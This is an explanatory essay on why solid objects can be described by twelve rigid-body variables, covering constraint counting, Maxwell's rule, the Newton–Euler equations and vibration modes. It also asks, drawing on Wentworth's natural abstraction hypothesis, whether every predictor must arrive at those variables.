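# Rigid bodies: how cohesion reduces an object's state to a few variables, and whether every predictor must use them

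## What it means to describe an object by where it is and how it moves

In mechanics, a rigid body is a solid object whose parts keep the same distances from one another while it moves. Every real solid bends a little under load, but stones, hammers, plates and wheels are close enough to rigid that engineers routinely compute their motion as if they were. Treating an object as rigid makes it possible to describe it with about a dozen numbers instead of tracking an unmanageable number of atoms. Mechanics and solid-state physics explain why this simplification works and where it fails. More recently, researchers studying what they call natural abstractions have asked whether any mind or machine that predicts the physical world would end up making the same simplification.

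### A thrown stone

A quartz stone weighing about a third of a kilogram contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms. Each atom has three position coordinates and three components of velocity, so a complete classical description of the stone at one moment takes 6 × 10²⁵ numbers. To predict where the stone will be in one second, we can replace these with twelve numbers: three for the position of its centre of mass, three for its orientation, three for the velocity of its centre of mass, and three for the axis and rate of its spin.

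The stone's microstate is the position and velocity of every atom in it. A degree of freedom is one of the independent numbers needed to specify a configuration, meaning where everything is but not how it moves. N atoms that could move freely would have 3N degrees of freedom. A rigid stone has only six, because the fixed distances between its atoms rule out almost every arrangement. Those six numbers give its pose, which is its position and orientation. Orientation takes three numbers because a single turn about some axis can bring the stone from any reference orientation to its present one, and it takes two numbers to specify the direction of the axis and one to specify the angle. The rigid-body state consists of the pose and the linear and angular velocity, twelve numbers in all.

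A forecast takes other inputs besides the state. Some are parameters, which stay the same during the flight, such as the stone's mass, its shape and how its mass is distributed. Others are outside forces, here gravity and the push of the air. Someone making the forecast can look up the parameters once but has to update the twelve numbers from moment to moment.

Going from the microstate to the twelve numbers is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a summary that many detailed states share. The position of the centre of mass, for instance, is the average of the atoms' positions weighted by their masses:

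R = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + m_N r_N) / M

where mᵢ and rᵢ are the mass and position of atom i and M is the total mass. An enormous number of different atomic arrangements give the same R.

Coarse-graining does not always produce a useful description. The number of atoms in the upper half of the stone, for example, summarises the microstate but is of little use. The rigid-body state is more useful because it is, to a very good approximation, closed, meaning that its future values follow from its present values and the outside forces, without any finer detail. Many natural-looking sets of variables are not closed. Position alone is not, since two stones can pass through the same point at different velocities and land in different places. The position and velocity of one surface atom are not closed either, because neighbouring atoms push it trillions of times a second and their positions are not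 in the set.

The number of variables a closed description needs depends on the object's surroundings and on the range of forecasts it must support. For a stone moving in a vacuum under uniform gravity, the position and velocity of the centre of mass form a closed description of six numbers, and the stone's spin has no effect on where it lands. In air, orientation matters too, because the drag on an irregular stone depends on which face it presents to the flow.

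A predictor is any system that turns past observations into forecasts. Examples include a child catching the stone, a dog, a ballistics program and a trained neural network.

### The gear and its summary

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has generalized this kind of summary from the example of a gear turning in a gearbox. The atoms in a small patch of the gear vibrate, and each atom's vibration carries some information about its neighbours. This correlation fades over a short distance, so an observer with a full record of the atoms in one patch could learn almost nothing about the atoms on the far side of the gear, except from the patch's average motion. The observer can use that average to estimate how fast the gear is turning, and from that the average motion of every other patch.

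Averaging the velocities of the atoms in a small patch of a gear gives a good estimate of the gear's rotation speed. At room temperature an iron atom moves at something like 400 metres per second in a constantly changing direction, while a patch five centimetres from the axle of a gear making three turns a second travels at about one metre per second. A single atom's velocity is therefore useless for estimating the rotation speed. But a cubic millimetre of steel holds nearly 10²⁰ atoms, and averaging over them cuts the random part to a few hundred-millionths of a metre per second. Dividing the magnitude of the average velocity by the distance from the axle then gives the rotation speed almost exactly. The ratio of the teeth gives the speed of the next gear, and so on through the gearbox.

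Wentworth describes this as a bottleneck, because a vast number of atomic motions in one place are relevant to a vast number elsewhere only through a single number. He calls any component of a model a "gear" if a short summary captures everything inside it that is relevant to the rest of the system. A resistor qualifies, because a circuit designer needs its resistance and the current through it and can ignore the molecules.

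Wentworth originally described the gear by its rotation speed, but when he returned to the example in 2021, he used its rotation angle. The speed determines how fast the output shaft turns, and the angle determines where its teeth are, but a closed description of a gear under a changing load needs both.

Wentworth's reason for modeling each gear separately is that more of the model stays usable when the gearbox changes. If a hammer blow breaks the middle gear, someone with a gear-by-gear model can keep most of it, since the upper gears still mesh with each other and so do the lower ones. Someone who treated the gearbox as a single box, and knew only how the wheel at one end responded to the handle at the other, would have to start again.

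He extends the example to rigid bodies. Gears mostly turn in place, but tables, pencils, hammers and rocks also travel, so their summary is longer and includes overall position, orientation and motion. On this account, people treat a rock as one object because they can use those few quantities in place of all its atoms to predict how things will move.

Wentworth claims only that the short summary answers a very broad range of questions, not all of them. He notes that predicting the sound an object makes when struck requires the vibrations of its parts, which the rigid-body state leaves out. Flexible objects are harder to summarize. A rope running over a pulley may have a short summary, but cloth folds in complicated ways, and the atoms in one small piece of it give little information about the rest beyond what the cloth is made of.

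He also left his readers to work out where temperature fits into the gearbox, which is a fair problem for his account. Heat spreads through metal, so in a gear that has had time to settle, the temperature of one patch is a good guide to the temperature of the others. Distant parts therefore share information that the rotation speed does not contain. Temperature usually makes no difference to the motion. But a steel gear ten centimetres across grows by about a tenth of a millimetre when it heats up by 100 degrees, which can be enough to close the gap between meshing teeth and jam the box. An engineer can treat temperature as a parameter while it stays nearly constant, but has to track it as a variable otherwise.

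### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021 Wentworth divided the general claim, which he called the natural abstraction hypothesis, into three parts. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away in space or time fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. When an onlooker sees a stone from ten metres away, for example, noise in the air, the light and the optics of the eye destroys the atomic detail but leaves the stone's outline and position. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language, such as where a stone is, which way up it lies and how fast it is going. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries, so a crow, a robot and an extraterrestrial physicist would all come to treat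 the stone much as a person does.

Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one, about which he hoped eventually to prove theorems. He proposed a kind of experiment for each. To test abstractability, a researcher simulates a realistic system in fine detail and measures whether the information that reaches distant parts has few dimensions. To test human-compatibility, the researcher uses the same simulation and checks whether people recognize the quantities that survive over distance. To test convergence, the researcher trains a predictor in a simulated world whose good summaries are already known and checks whether those summaries appear inside the predictor.

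His interest in the question comes from alignment. People care about trees and other people, not about arrangements of atoms, and users could specify what they want from an AI system much more easily if it formed the same concepts they do.

John Wentworth (2025) states the claim most strongly in *The Plan*, a yearly account of his research, using the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so the uncertainty grows exponentially over time. An observer whose first measurements were even slightly imperfect can soon use only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Wentworth adds that the same holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the collisions destroy the rest of the information in the gas itself.

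A stone needs a different argument from a gas. It has a pose, meaning a position and orientation, because cohesion keeps its atoms beside the same neighbours for years, and a gas lacks that cohesion. These two variables are the most useful ones for a stone, but they change throughout its flight, whereas the energy of an isolated gas stays constant. The gas example shows that physics alone can limit what any observer can predict, but it does not show that pose is the corresponding summary for a solid.

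### Whether the summary works and whether every predictor needs it

Someone can test whether the rigid-body state is good enough to predict with by throwing a stone, computing its path from the twelve numbers and measuring the error. Measuring stones can't settle the separate question of whether every predictor has to arrive at that state, because that question is about predictors.

An object's state may have more than one excellent summary. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin *Natural Latents* with this difficulty, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. One predictor of the stone's motion might store the centre of mass and three angles. Another might store the positions of three paint marks on the surface and never represent a centre or an angle. If we know where the marks are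 on the stone, we can compute each description from the other, so the difference is arguably one of notation. A third predictor might keep recordings of a million earlier throws, find the one whose opening frames best match the present throw, and replay what came next. Nothing in it resembles a list of twelve numbers, yet its forecasts for familiar throws could be as good as any other predictor's, though it would probably do badly with unfamiliar ones.

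Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless think convergence is usual in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognize, and that engineers have merged separately trained networks. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns concepts in general, not the pose of a moving object. Networks might also agree with one another, and with people, because they were trained on photographs and text that people produced. Wentworth and Lorell look for a mathematical guarantee of convergence in what they call a natural latent, a variable that accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common and that an observer can work out from any one part.

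Even a proof of convergence would leave open what it means for a predictor to "have" a variable such as a stone's position. The claim has three versions, which differ in strength. The variable is recoverable if an outsider could compute it from the predictor's internal state, separated if the predictor stores it separately for each object, and used if the predictor's forecasts depend on it.

Recoverability is a weak requirement. A camera's memory card that holds a film of the flight meets it, because software can compute the stone's pose from the frames, even though the card predicts nothing. A predictor can also use information about each object without storing it separately. Suppose it follows two stones by storing the midpoint between them and the distance and direction from one to the other. Its forecasts depend on both quantities, and either stone's position is easy to compute from them,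 but no part of its memory describes one stone alone. Conversely, a program could keep a separate record of each stone that its forecasting routine never reads.

The research on natural abstractions bears more directly on recoverability than on the other two. Wentworth says that the mathematics of natural latents explains a lot about what information a system needs to pass around and much less about how to represent it. To find out whether a predictor uses a variable, a researcher has to change the internal quantity and see whether the forecast changes with it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a similar standard for claims about the inner workings of language models. It requires evidence that a pathway inside the model is more necessary to the result than a carefully matched decoy, not just that something can be decoded from the pathway.

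## An ideal rigid body: six coordinates and a closed law of motion

In the strict sense, a body is rigid if the distance between every pair of its particles stays the same for all time. For particles i and j at positions rᵢ and rⱼ, the condition is

|rᵢ − rⱼ| = cᵢⱼ

with a constant cᵢⱼ for each pair. Real solids meet it only approximately, since their atoms vibrate. *Rigid Body Motion*, a chapter of lecture notes from Rutgers University, uses it to reduce the motion of a body's many particles to a problem with six degrees of freedom. Getting from constant distances to six numbers takes some counting. Showing that the six numbers and their rates of change predict their own future takes some mechanics, most of which turns out to hold for bodies that are not rigid at all.

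### Counting the freedoms

One particle has three coordinates. Two have six, but fixing the distance between them leaves five. For a dumbbell with a point mass at each end, three coordinates locate one end and two give the direction of the bar. Spinning the bar about its own length moves neither mass, so it adds no coordinate.

A third particle off the line through the first two adds three coordinates and two fixed distances, so the total rises from five to six. The extra degree of freedom is rotation about that line, which now moves the third particle. A fourth particle outside the plane of the first three adds three coordinates and three fixed distances, so the total stays at six.

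From the fifth particle on, each new particle adds more distances than coordinates. The fifth particle's distances to three earlier particles already confine it to two points, which are mirror images in the plane of those three. Its distance to the remaining particle only determines which of the two points it occupies. This removes no degree of freedom, because the fifth particle could not move from one point to the other without changing the first three distances.

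| Particles | Coordinates | Pair distances | Independent distances | Redundant distances | Degrees of freedom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 45 | 24 | 21 | 6 |

A set of n particles has n(n − 1)/2 pair distances, of which 3n − 6 are independent when n is at least three. The quartz stone, with its 10²⁵ atoms, has about 5 × 10⁴⁹ pair distances, but only about 3 × 10²⁵ of them are independent. Fixing these distances leaves six degrees of freedom, the same number as for four particles.

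Deriglazov (2023), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of asymmetric rigid body*, proves the general case by picking four particles that do not lie in one plane and drawing an arrow from the first to each of the other three. The three arrows have nine components. Rigidity fixes their lengths and the angles between them, which gives six constraints and leaves three degrees of freedom for their shared orientation. An arrow from the first particle to any further particle is a sum of fixed multiples of these three arrows, and three more constraints determine the multiples. For n particles, the constraints add up to 6 + 3(n − 4) = 3n − 6, which leaves six of the 3n coordinates free. The position of the first particle and the orientation of the three arrows therefore determine the position of every other particle.

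Constant distances between a body's points do not rule out reflection. A left shoe and its mirror image have the same internal distances, but no rotation turns one into the other. *Rigid Body Motion* uses continuity to exclude reflections. The matrix that describes a body's orientation has determinant +1, and a reflection would make it −1. A body that moves continuously cannot jump from one value to the other, so it never becomes its mirror image.

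### Maxwell's rule

Atoms in a stone interact mainly with their close neighbours, so nothing directly fixes each atom's distance from all the others. It therefore matters how many fixed distances are enough to keep the stone rigid. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked this out in 1864 for frames, the skeletons of bridges and roofs. He treated a frame as points connected by straight pieces, each resisting a change in its length with a force along its line. He called a frame stiff if the distance between any two points cannot change unless some piece changes length. His rule is that a stiff frame of N points in three dimensions needs 3N − 6 connecting pieces.

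The reason is easiest to see in the velocities. A bar between points i and j keeps its length, at least for the moment, if

(rᵢ − rⱼ) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) = 0

which means that neither end moves toward or away from the other along the bar. This is one linear equation in the 3N components of velocity. Without any bars, all 3N components are free. Each bar adds an equation, and each new equation removes one degree of freedom unless the equations already in place imply it. Sliding the whole frame in any of three directions, or turning it about any of three axes, satisfies the equation for every possible bar. Adding bars can therefore never take the count below six.

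A bar is redundant if its equation follows from the others, and redundant bars can make Maxwell's rule fail. Lubensky, Kane and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Phonons and elasticity in critically coordinated lattices*. In the plane, the rule requires 2N − 3 bars for N corners, so two squares that share a side, with six corners, require nine. Their sides provide seven bars, and a diagonal across the left square makes eight. The left square is then rigid, but the right one can still lean into a parallelogram. A ninth bar across the right square makes the whole frame rigid, but a second diagonal in the left square is redundant and leaves the right one free to lean.

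That second diagonal does have an effect. If a builder forces in one that is slightly too long, it pushes on its two corners and the other bars of the square push and pull back, with the forces in balance at every corner and no outside load. Engineers call such a pattern a state of self-stress. Each added bar either removes a degree of freedom or creates one more independent state of self-stress, and the corrected rule counts both. *When is a symmetric pin-jointed framework isostatic?* (2008) gives the version for three dimensions:

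m − s = 3j − b − 6

where j is the number of joints, b the number of bars, m the number of independent ways the frame can change shape and s the number of independent self-stresses. It follows from linear algebra. If r of the b bar equations are independent, the frame has 3j − r freedoms in all, six of which are motions of the whole, so m = 3j − r − 6. The redundant equations number s = b − r. Subtracting one expression from the other eliminates r. For ten particles with all 45 distances fixed, m is zero and the formula gives s = 21, the number of redundant distances in the table.

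Even with the right number of bars and none obviously redundant, a frame in space can still move. Schulze and Whiteley illustrate this in *Rigidity and Scene Analysis* with the double banana. Each banana is a rigid frame made of two tetrahedra glued together along a face, with five corners and nine bars. Two bananas joined at both tips have eight corners and 18 bars, exactly 3 × 8 − 6, but each half can swing about the line through the tips. Both halves fix the distance between the tips, so one of the 18 bars is redundant. Mathematicians have a complete test for frames in the plane that uses only the pattern of connections, but Schulze and Whiteley list the three-dimensional version as an open problem.

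A body with every pair distance fixed avoids these difficulties because it already has every bar it might need. But Maxwell's rule requires only 3N − 6 bars. Each bar joins two points, so each point has an average of 6 − 12/N neighbours, which is almost exactly six for a stone. Quartz is rigid with fewer neighbours per atom because its chemical bonds resist bending as well as stretching.

### What the twelve numbers leave out

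To use the six coordinates, it helps to attach a set of axes to the body, with their origin at the centre of mass. Particle i has a fixed position bᵢ relative to these axes. If R is the position of the centre of mass and A is the rotation that takes the body from a reference orientation to its present one, then

rᵢ = R + A bᵢ

Baraff (1997), in *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling*, a set of course notes for people writing simulators, differentiates this to get the velocity of every particle:

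vᵢ = V + ω × (rᵢ − R)

Here V is the velocity of the centre of mass and ω is the angular velocity, an arrow along the spin axis whose length is the rate of spin. × is the cross product, which gives an arrow at right angles to both of its inputs. The twelve numbers of the rigid-body state, together with the fixed positions bᵢ, determine the entire microstate of an ideal rigid body.

That list is as long as the list of atoms, but predicting the motion takes only a short summary of it. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026), a paper on estimating such quantities from data, describes each rigid body by ten inertial parameters. One is the mass, three locate the centre of mass relative to a marked point on the body, and six make up the inertia matrix, which measures how hard the body is to spin about each axis. A two-kilogram brick measuring 20 by 10 by 6 centimetres has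 a moment of inertia of about 0.0023 kg m² about its long axis and 0.0083 about its shortest. The same torque, or turning force, therefore speeds up its spin nearly four times as quickly about the long axis as about the shortest. An engineer can eliminate six of the ten parameters by placing the origin at the centre of mass and lining up the axes with the body's directions of symmetry or balance, which leaves only the mass and three moments of inertia.

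Not every set of ten numbers describes a possible object. The moment about the x axis adds up each particle's mass times y² + z², and the moments about the other two axes add up x² + z² and x² + y² in the same way. The sum of any two moments must therefore be at least as large as the third. No arrangement of mass could produce moments of 1, 1 and 3, even though all three are positive. *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) points out that earlier work usually checked only for positive mass and positive moments, which would not rule out such a set.

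Two bodies with the same ten parameters respond identically to the same force and torque, whatever their shapes. A uniform ball and a uniform cube of equal mass have equal moments of inertia about every axis through the centre if the cube's edge is about 1.55 times the ball's radius. In empty space, an observer who could only push them and record the response could not tell them apart. On a table the difference would be obvious, because only the ball rolls.

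Shape can take far more numbers to specify than all the other parameters combined. A scan of an irregular stone with 2,000 surface points has 6,000 coordinates. A forecaster needs them to predict where the stone will touch the ground or how the air will push on it. Baraff's program keeps parameters and state apart. It sets the mass and inertia once, before the run, and then updates only the position, orientation, and linear and angular momentum.

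The program's state has 18 numbers, though, because it stores orientation as a matrix of nine entries. An improved version uses quaternions, which store orientation as four numbers and reduce the total to 13. Rounding errors slowly distort the matrix until it no longer represents a pure rotation and the simulated object looks skewed. Quaternions suffer much less from this. Three numbers would be the minimum, but nearly identical orientations can then have very different numbers. *Rigid Body Motion* describes an orientation by the axis and angle of a single turn, so turns of +179° and −179° about the same axis have very different angles even though the orientations differ by only two degrees. Orientations also do not add like positions, because the order of turns matters. A quarter turn of a book about a vertical axis followed by one about a horizontal axis leaves it facing differently from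 the same two turns in the opposite order. An ideal rigid body has a twelve-dimensional state, but a search of a working simulator's memory might not find a list of exactly twelve numbers.

### From Newton's law for particles to a closed law for the body

The constant distances establish that twelve numbers describe the body at one moment. To show that they also predict its motion, we can begin with Newton's law for each particle,

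mᵢ aᵢ = Fᵢ + Σⱼ fᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the particle's acceleration, Fᵢ is the force on it from outside the body, such as gravity, and fᵢⱼ is the force on it from particle j. *Torque*, a set of notes from the University of British Columbia, carries the argument through for a piece of wood, with imaginary steel rods in place of the forces between atoms.

Adding up the equations for all the particles brings in every internal force together with its opposite, since the force on i from j is equal and opposite to the force on j from i. The internal forces cancel, leaving

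M dV/dt = F

where F is the total outside force. The centre of mass accelerates like a single particle that has the whole mass and feels the whole outside force, however complicated the forces inside may be.

For the rotation, we multiply each equation by the particle's position relative to the centre of mass, using the cross product, and add again. Each pair of particles now contributes (rᵢ − rⱼ) × fᵢⱼ. The cross product of two parallel arrows is zero, so the contribution vanishes if the force acts along the line between the particles. What remains is

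dL/dt = τ

where L is the angular momentum about the centre of mass, the sum of mᵢ(rᵢ − R) × vᵢ, and τ is the total outside torque, the sum of (rᵢ − R) × Fᵢ. The equation holds even while the centre of mass is accelerating, because the extra terms are proportional to the sum of mᵢ(rᵢ − R), which is zero by the definition of the centre of mass.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare identifies the key assumption as internal forces acting along the line between particles. *Fundamental Equations*, from a University of Texas mechanics course, makes the same assumption and considers it mild. It is not strictly true of quartz, where the force on an atom depends partly on the angles between bonds and need not point toward any one neighbour. The internal forces still have no net torque, because turning the whole stone without deforming it leaves its internal energy unchanged, so they do no work during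 the turn. Deriglazov likewise notes that angular momentum is conserved because the laws are the same in every direction.

Neither derivation assumes the body is rigid. The steel rods in *Torque* enter only as forces between pairs of particles, so the algebra would be the same if the rods stretched, broke or were absent. Both laws also hold for a litre of water or a cloud of gas.

However, these laws do not predict what a cloud of gas will do. Together they amount to six equations, while a cloud of N particles has 3N coordinates. The outside force and torque depend on where each particle is, which R and L do not determine. L does not determine the velocities either. If half the particles circle clockwise and half anticlockwise, the total angular momentum can be zero, as it is for a cloud at rest.

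Rigidity supplies what is missing in both places. Because rᵢ = R + A bᵢ, the position of every particle follows from the pose, and so the outside force and torque become functions of the rigid-body state. Because vᵢ = V + ω × (rᵢ − R), all the particles share one ω, and the angular momentum reduces to

L = I ω, with I = A I₀ Aᵀ

where I₀ is the constant inertia matrix in the body's own axes and Aᵀ is the inverse of the rotation A. Anyone who knows the orientation can convert angular momentum into angular velocity and back. Substituting this into the law for L gives the Newton–Euler equations:

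M dV/dt = F

I dω/dt + ω × (I ω) = τ

The outside force F and torque τ now depend only on R, A, V, ω and perhaps the time. A simulator can therefore repeat the same four steps indefinitely:

1. Use the present state and the fixed shape to find where the outside forces act on the body.
2. Add up the forces and the torques.
3. Compute dV/dt and dω/dt from the Newton–Euler equations.
4. Advance the two velocities, the position and the orientation by a small interval of time.

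At no point does the simulator need to know the forces between the particles. Those forces take whatever values keep the distances constant.

The term ω × (I ω) arises because the inertia matrix turns with the body, and it has no counterpart in the motion of the centre of mass. Baraff observes that a body floating in space with no torque on it keeps its angular momentum but may still change its angular velocity. This is why a brick thrown with a tumbling spin wobbles, and it would do so even without air. Uniform gravity does not affect the spin because its torques about the centre of mass sum to zero.

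Deriglazov derives the same equations without assuming anything about the centre of mass, energy or angular momentum. He treats the n particles as a single point in a space of 3n dimensions, and the constraints confine that point to a six-dimensional surface. The rule that generates the equations of motion for any constrained system then gives 3n equations containing one unknown multiplier for each independent constraint. The multipliers stand in for the forces in the rods, and they drop out when he rewrites the equations for the body as a whole. He also shows that the energy of rotation stays constant when no outside forces act. In an ideal rigid body, none of that energy can go into internal vibration.

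If the wind is changing, the forecaster needs the wind as well as the twelve numbers, either as a known function of time or as part of a larger closed description. When a body rests on the ground at several points, its state may not determine the force at each point, a problem that belongs to contact mechanics. Other forecasts need fewer than twelve numbers. A smooth uniform ball looks the same from every side and has the same moment of inertia about every axis, so its orientation does not affect its flight, and the other nine numbers form a closed description.

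### A cloud of particles in an uneven field

The centre of mass of a cloud of free particles obeys the same law as that of a stone, so comparing the two isolates what rigidity contributes. In uniform gravity the comparison shows no difference, because the total force is M times g however the particles are arranged, and both centres of mass follow the same parabola.

The Earth's gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. Suppose two free particles of equal mass, whose pull on each other is negligible, have their centre of mass at rest three Earth radii from the Earth's centre. If the particles are close together, each accelerates downward at 9.8/9, or about 1.09 metres per second squared, and so does the centre of mass. If one is at two Earth radii and the other directly above it at four, their accelerations are 2.45 and 0.61, and the centre of mass accelerates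 at their average, about 1.53. The centre of mass has the same position and velocity in both cases, but its acceleration is 40 per cent greater in the second. The law M dV/dt = F holds in both cases, but the position and velocity of the centre of mass are not enough to predict its motion.

If a rigid, weightless rod two Earth radii long connects the separated particles, their centre of mass accelerates at 1.53 m/s² when the rod points at the Earth, the same as before, and at about 0.93 m/s² when the rod lies crosswise at the same height. The acceleration still depends on how the mass is arranged, but the rod's length is a fixed parameter and its direction is part of the rigid-body state, so a forecaster can compute the force now and at every later moment. Without the rod, the separation is not part of that state, and it grows because the lower particle falls faster than the upper one. The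 average pull changes as the gap widens.

A simpler field makes it possible to write down exactly what information is missing. Let the particles move along a line, and let a particle at position x have acceleration αx², where α is a constant. Averaging over particles of equal mass gives

d²X/dt² = α(X² + s²)

where X is the position of the centre of mass and s² is the variance of the particles' positions, a measure of how spread out they are. Adding s² to the list of variables does not close the description. The rate of change of s² depends on whether the particles farther out are moving outward or inward. The rate of change of that quantity depends in turn on the variance of the velocities and on how lopsided the cloud is. Each new variable brings in others, and in general the list keeps growing until it holds as much information as the positions and velocities of all the particles.

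Suppose instead that the particles form a rigid pair a distance 2ℓ apart, free to turn in a plane, and that the field still acts along the x direction with a strength that depends only on x. Then

s² = ℓ² cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the rod and the x direction. The spread is a function of orientation, and the list ends there.

An uneven field does not always expose the difference. If the acceleration changes in proportion to x, as it does for particles on identical ideal springs, the average force equals the force at the average position. The motion of the centre of mass can then be predicted from the centre of mass alone, even for a gas. The spread of the particles matters only if the field strength varies nonlinearly with position.

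The Earth's gravity is so nearly uniform across anything a person can throw that the correction for its variation is smaller than one part in 10¹². In a vacuum, a handful of sand and a stone of the same mass, thrown at the same velocity, therefore follow the same path. Air makes a much larger difference between them, because the drag on the stone follows from its rigid-body state and shape, while the drag on the sand depends on how far the grains have spread, and so on each grain's velocity as it left the hand.

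## Why real solids are almost rigid

In an ideal rigid body, the distances between points are constant by definition. In a real solid, forces between neighbouring atoms keep these distances nearly constant. Whether they are constant enough for the Newton–Euler equations to apply depends on the object's size and stiffness, and on how abruptly something pushes it.

### Atoms near an energy minimum

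Two iron atoms attract each other when they are slightly too far apart and repel each other when they are slightly too close, so their potential energy is lowest at some separation in between. Similarly, the atoms in a piece of iron have an arrangement in which shifting any of them slightly relative to the others raises the energy. Pulling one atom out of the metal takes about 4.3 electronvolts, roughly 170 times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature, k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The atoms therefore vibrate about their positions and rarely leave them.

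Let u₁ to u₃N be the displacements of the N atoms from the lowest-energy arrangement, three numbers per atom. For small displacements the potential energy is approximately

U ≈ U₀ + ½ Σ K_ab u_a u_b

where the sum runs over all pairs of displacements and the constants K_ab describe the stiffness of the bonds. No term in the displacements alone appears, because the energy has zero slope at a minimum. Newton's law for each displacement is then

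m_a d²u_a/dt² = −Σ_b K_ab u_b

Each atom's acceleration depends on its neighbours' displacements, so these 3N equations are tangled together. A change of coordinates untangles them. With two atoms of mass m on a line, joined by a spring of stiffness κ, the equations are m d²u₁/dt² = κ(u₂ − u₁) and m d²u₂/dt² = −κ(u₂ − u₁). Adding them shows that u₁ + u₂ has no acceleration, so the pair as a whole drifts freely. Subtracting them gives

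d²(u₂ − u₁)/dt² = −(2κ/m)(u₂ − u₁)

so the separation oscillates at the angular frequency √(2κ/m), whatever the drift.

The same procedure works for any number of atoms. *Small Oscillations. Normal Modes* (2010), course notes from Utah State University, gives the general result that motion near a stable equilibrium is approximately a sum of normal modes, simple oscillations in which the whole body vibrates at a single frequency. A solid of N atoms has 3N independent patterns of motion, but six of them shift or turn the solid as a whole and have zero frequency, because no force pulls it back. That leaves 3N − 6 normal modes. *Frustrated Quantum Magnets* similarly separates the position of a piece of solid from its internal variables. The centre of mass has only kinetic energy, and the forces between atoms affect only the internal variables.

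Rotation needs some care, because half a turn carries most atoms far from where they started, and the formula for U assumes small displacements. Physicists solve this by measuring the displacements in axes that turn with the body:

rᵢ = R + A(bᵢ + uᵢ)

This is the formula for an ideal rigid body with a small vibration uᵢ added to each fixed position bᵢ. A vibrating body has no unique orientation, so A is chosen to make the sum of mᵢ bᵢ × uᵢ zero, which means the displacements contain no overall rotation. The sum of mᵢuᵢ is also zero, because R is the centre of mass. These six conditions leave 3N − 6 numbers to describe the vibrations. The vibrations separate exactly from the motion of the centre of mass, but not quite exactly from the rotation, because a spinning body stretches and the stretching changes its spin.

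### The gap below the lowest mode

Three equal atoms in a row can vibrate along the line in two ways. The outer atoms can move in opposite directions while the middle one stays still, at an angular frequency of √(κ/m), or they can move together against the middle one, at √(3κ/m). For a row of n atoms, the lowest frequency is 2√(κ/m) sin(π/2n), which falls roughly as 1/n.

A row of iron atoms 10 centimetres long contains about 4 × 10⁸ atoms. Its fastest vibration, in which neighbours move in opposite directions, has a frequency of about 6.4 × 10¹² hertz if the springs between atoms are stiff enough to match the speed of sound in steel. Multiplying this by sin(π/2n), where n is the number of atoms, gives about 25,000 hertz for the slowest vibration. This is more than a hundred million times slower than the fastest vibration, but still far faster than any motion a hand can make.

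A solid therefore has six zero-frequency modes, separated by a gap from an enormous number of vibrations at higher frequencies. A forecaster can usually ignore the vibrations, provided that the outside forces vary much more slowly than the lowest-frequency vibration, the body deforms little under load, and any vibrations die away into heat. The gap narrows as bodies get larger. Making an object a hundred times bigger in every direction lowers the frequencies of its large-scale vibrations a hundredfold.

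### A steel bar

A steel bar of length L = 10 cm, with a square cross-section of side h = 1 cm, has a mass of about 79 grams and contains about 8 × 10²³ atoms. Its density ρ is 7,850 kg/m³. Its Young's modulus E, the stress needed per unit of fractional stretch, is 2 × 10¹¹ pascals. Sound travels along the bar at √(E/ρ), or about 5,050 metres per second.

In the slowest lengthwise vibration, the ends move apart and together while the middle stays still. One cycle takes as long as sound needs to travel the length of the bar and back, so

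f_long = (1/2L) √(E/ρ) ≈ 25 kHz

Bending is slower, because a thin bar resists bending less than stretching. For a free bar, the standard theory of thin beams gives

f_bend ≈ 1.03 (h/L²) √(E/ρ) ≈ 5.2 kHz

where the factor 1.03 comes from requiring that no force or torque acts on the free ends. A bar only ten times as long as it is thick is somewhat slower than this theory predicts, and correcting for its thickness lowers the frequency by about 3 per cent, to 5.0 kHz. One cycle lasts 0.2 milliseconds.

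Suppose someone shakes the bar at a frequency f. The bending responds like a spring under a varying load, with an amplitude

1 / (1 − f²/f_bend²)

times the bend that the same force would cause if it were steady. At five shakes a second the factor differs from one by a millionth. At every instant, then, the bar has almost exactly the shape it would have under a steady load of that size. Its shape follows from the forces acting now and adds no variable to the state.

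A single push can leave the bar vibrating only if it is short. If the force rises and falls as a bell curve of width τ, the leftover vibration is e^(−(2πf_bend τ)²/2) times what an instantaneous blow with the same total momentum would cause. This fraction is 0.7 per cent for a width of 0.1 milliseconds and about three billionths for 0.2 milliseconds. A shove with the thumb takes hundreds of times longer. A hammer tap can be shorter than 0.1 milliseconds, which is why it makes the bar ring. The faster the force changes, the more of the modes above the lowest it excites.

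Deformation under load can be small even when a hand accelerates the bar as fast as gravity would. Pushing one end along the bar's length with an acceleration a of 10 m/s² means that the pushed end has to drive all the material in front of it. The stress there is ρLa, and the strain, the fractional change in length, is

ε = ρLa/E ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸

The strain falls to zero at the free end, so the bar shortens by only 2 nanometres, about eight atomic spacings. Bending produces larger changes. When the bar rests on supports at its two ends, its middle sags by about 60 nanometres under its own weight.

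The strain can also be written as a/(4L f_long²), so low strain and high frequency have the same cause. A soft rubber bar with the same dimensions, a Young's modulus of 2 million pascals and a density of 1,100 kg/m³ has a lowest bending frequency of about 42 hertz. It sags by almost a millimetre across the same supports and wobbles visibly.

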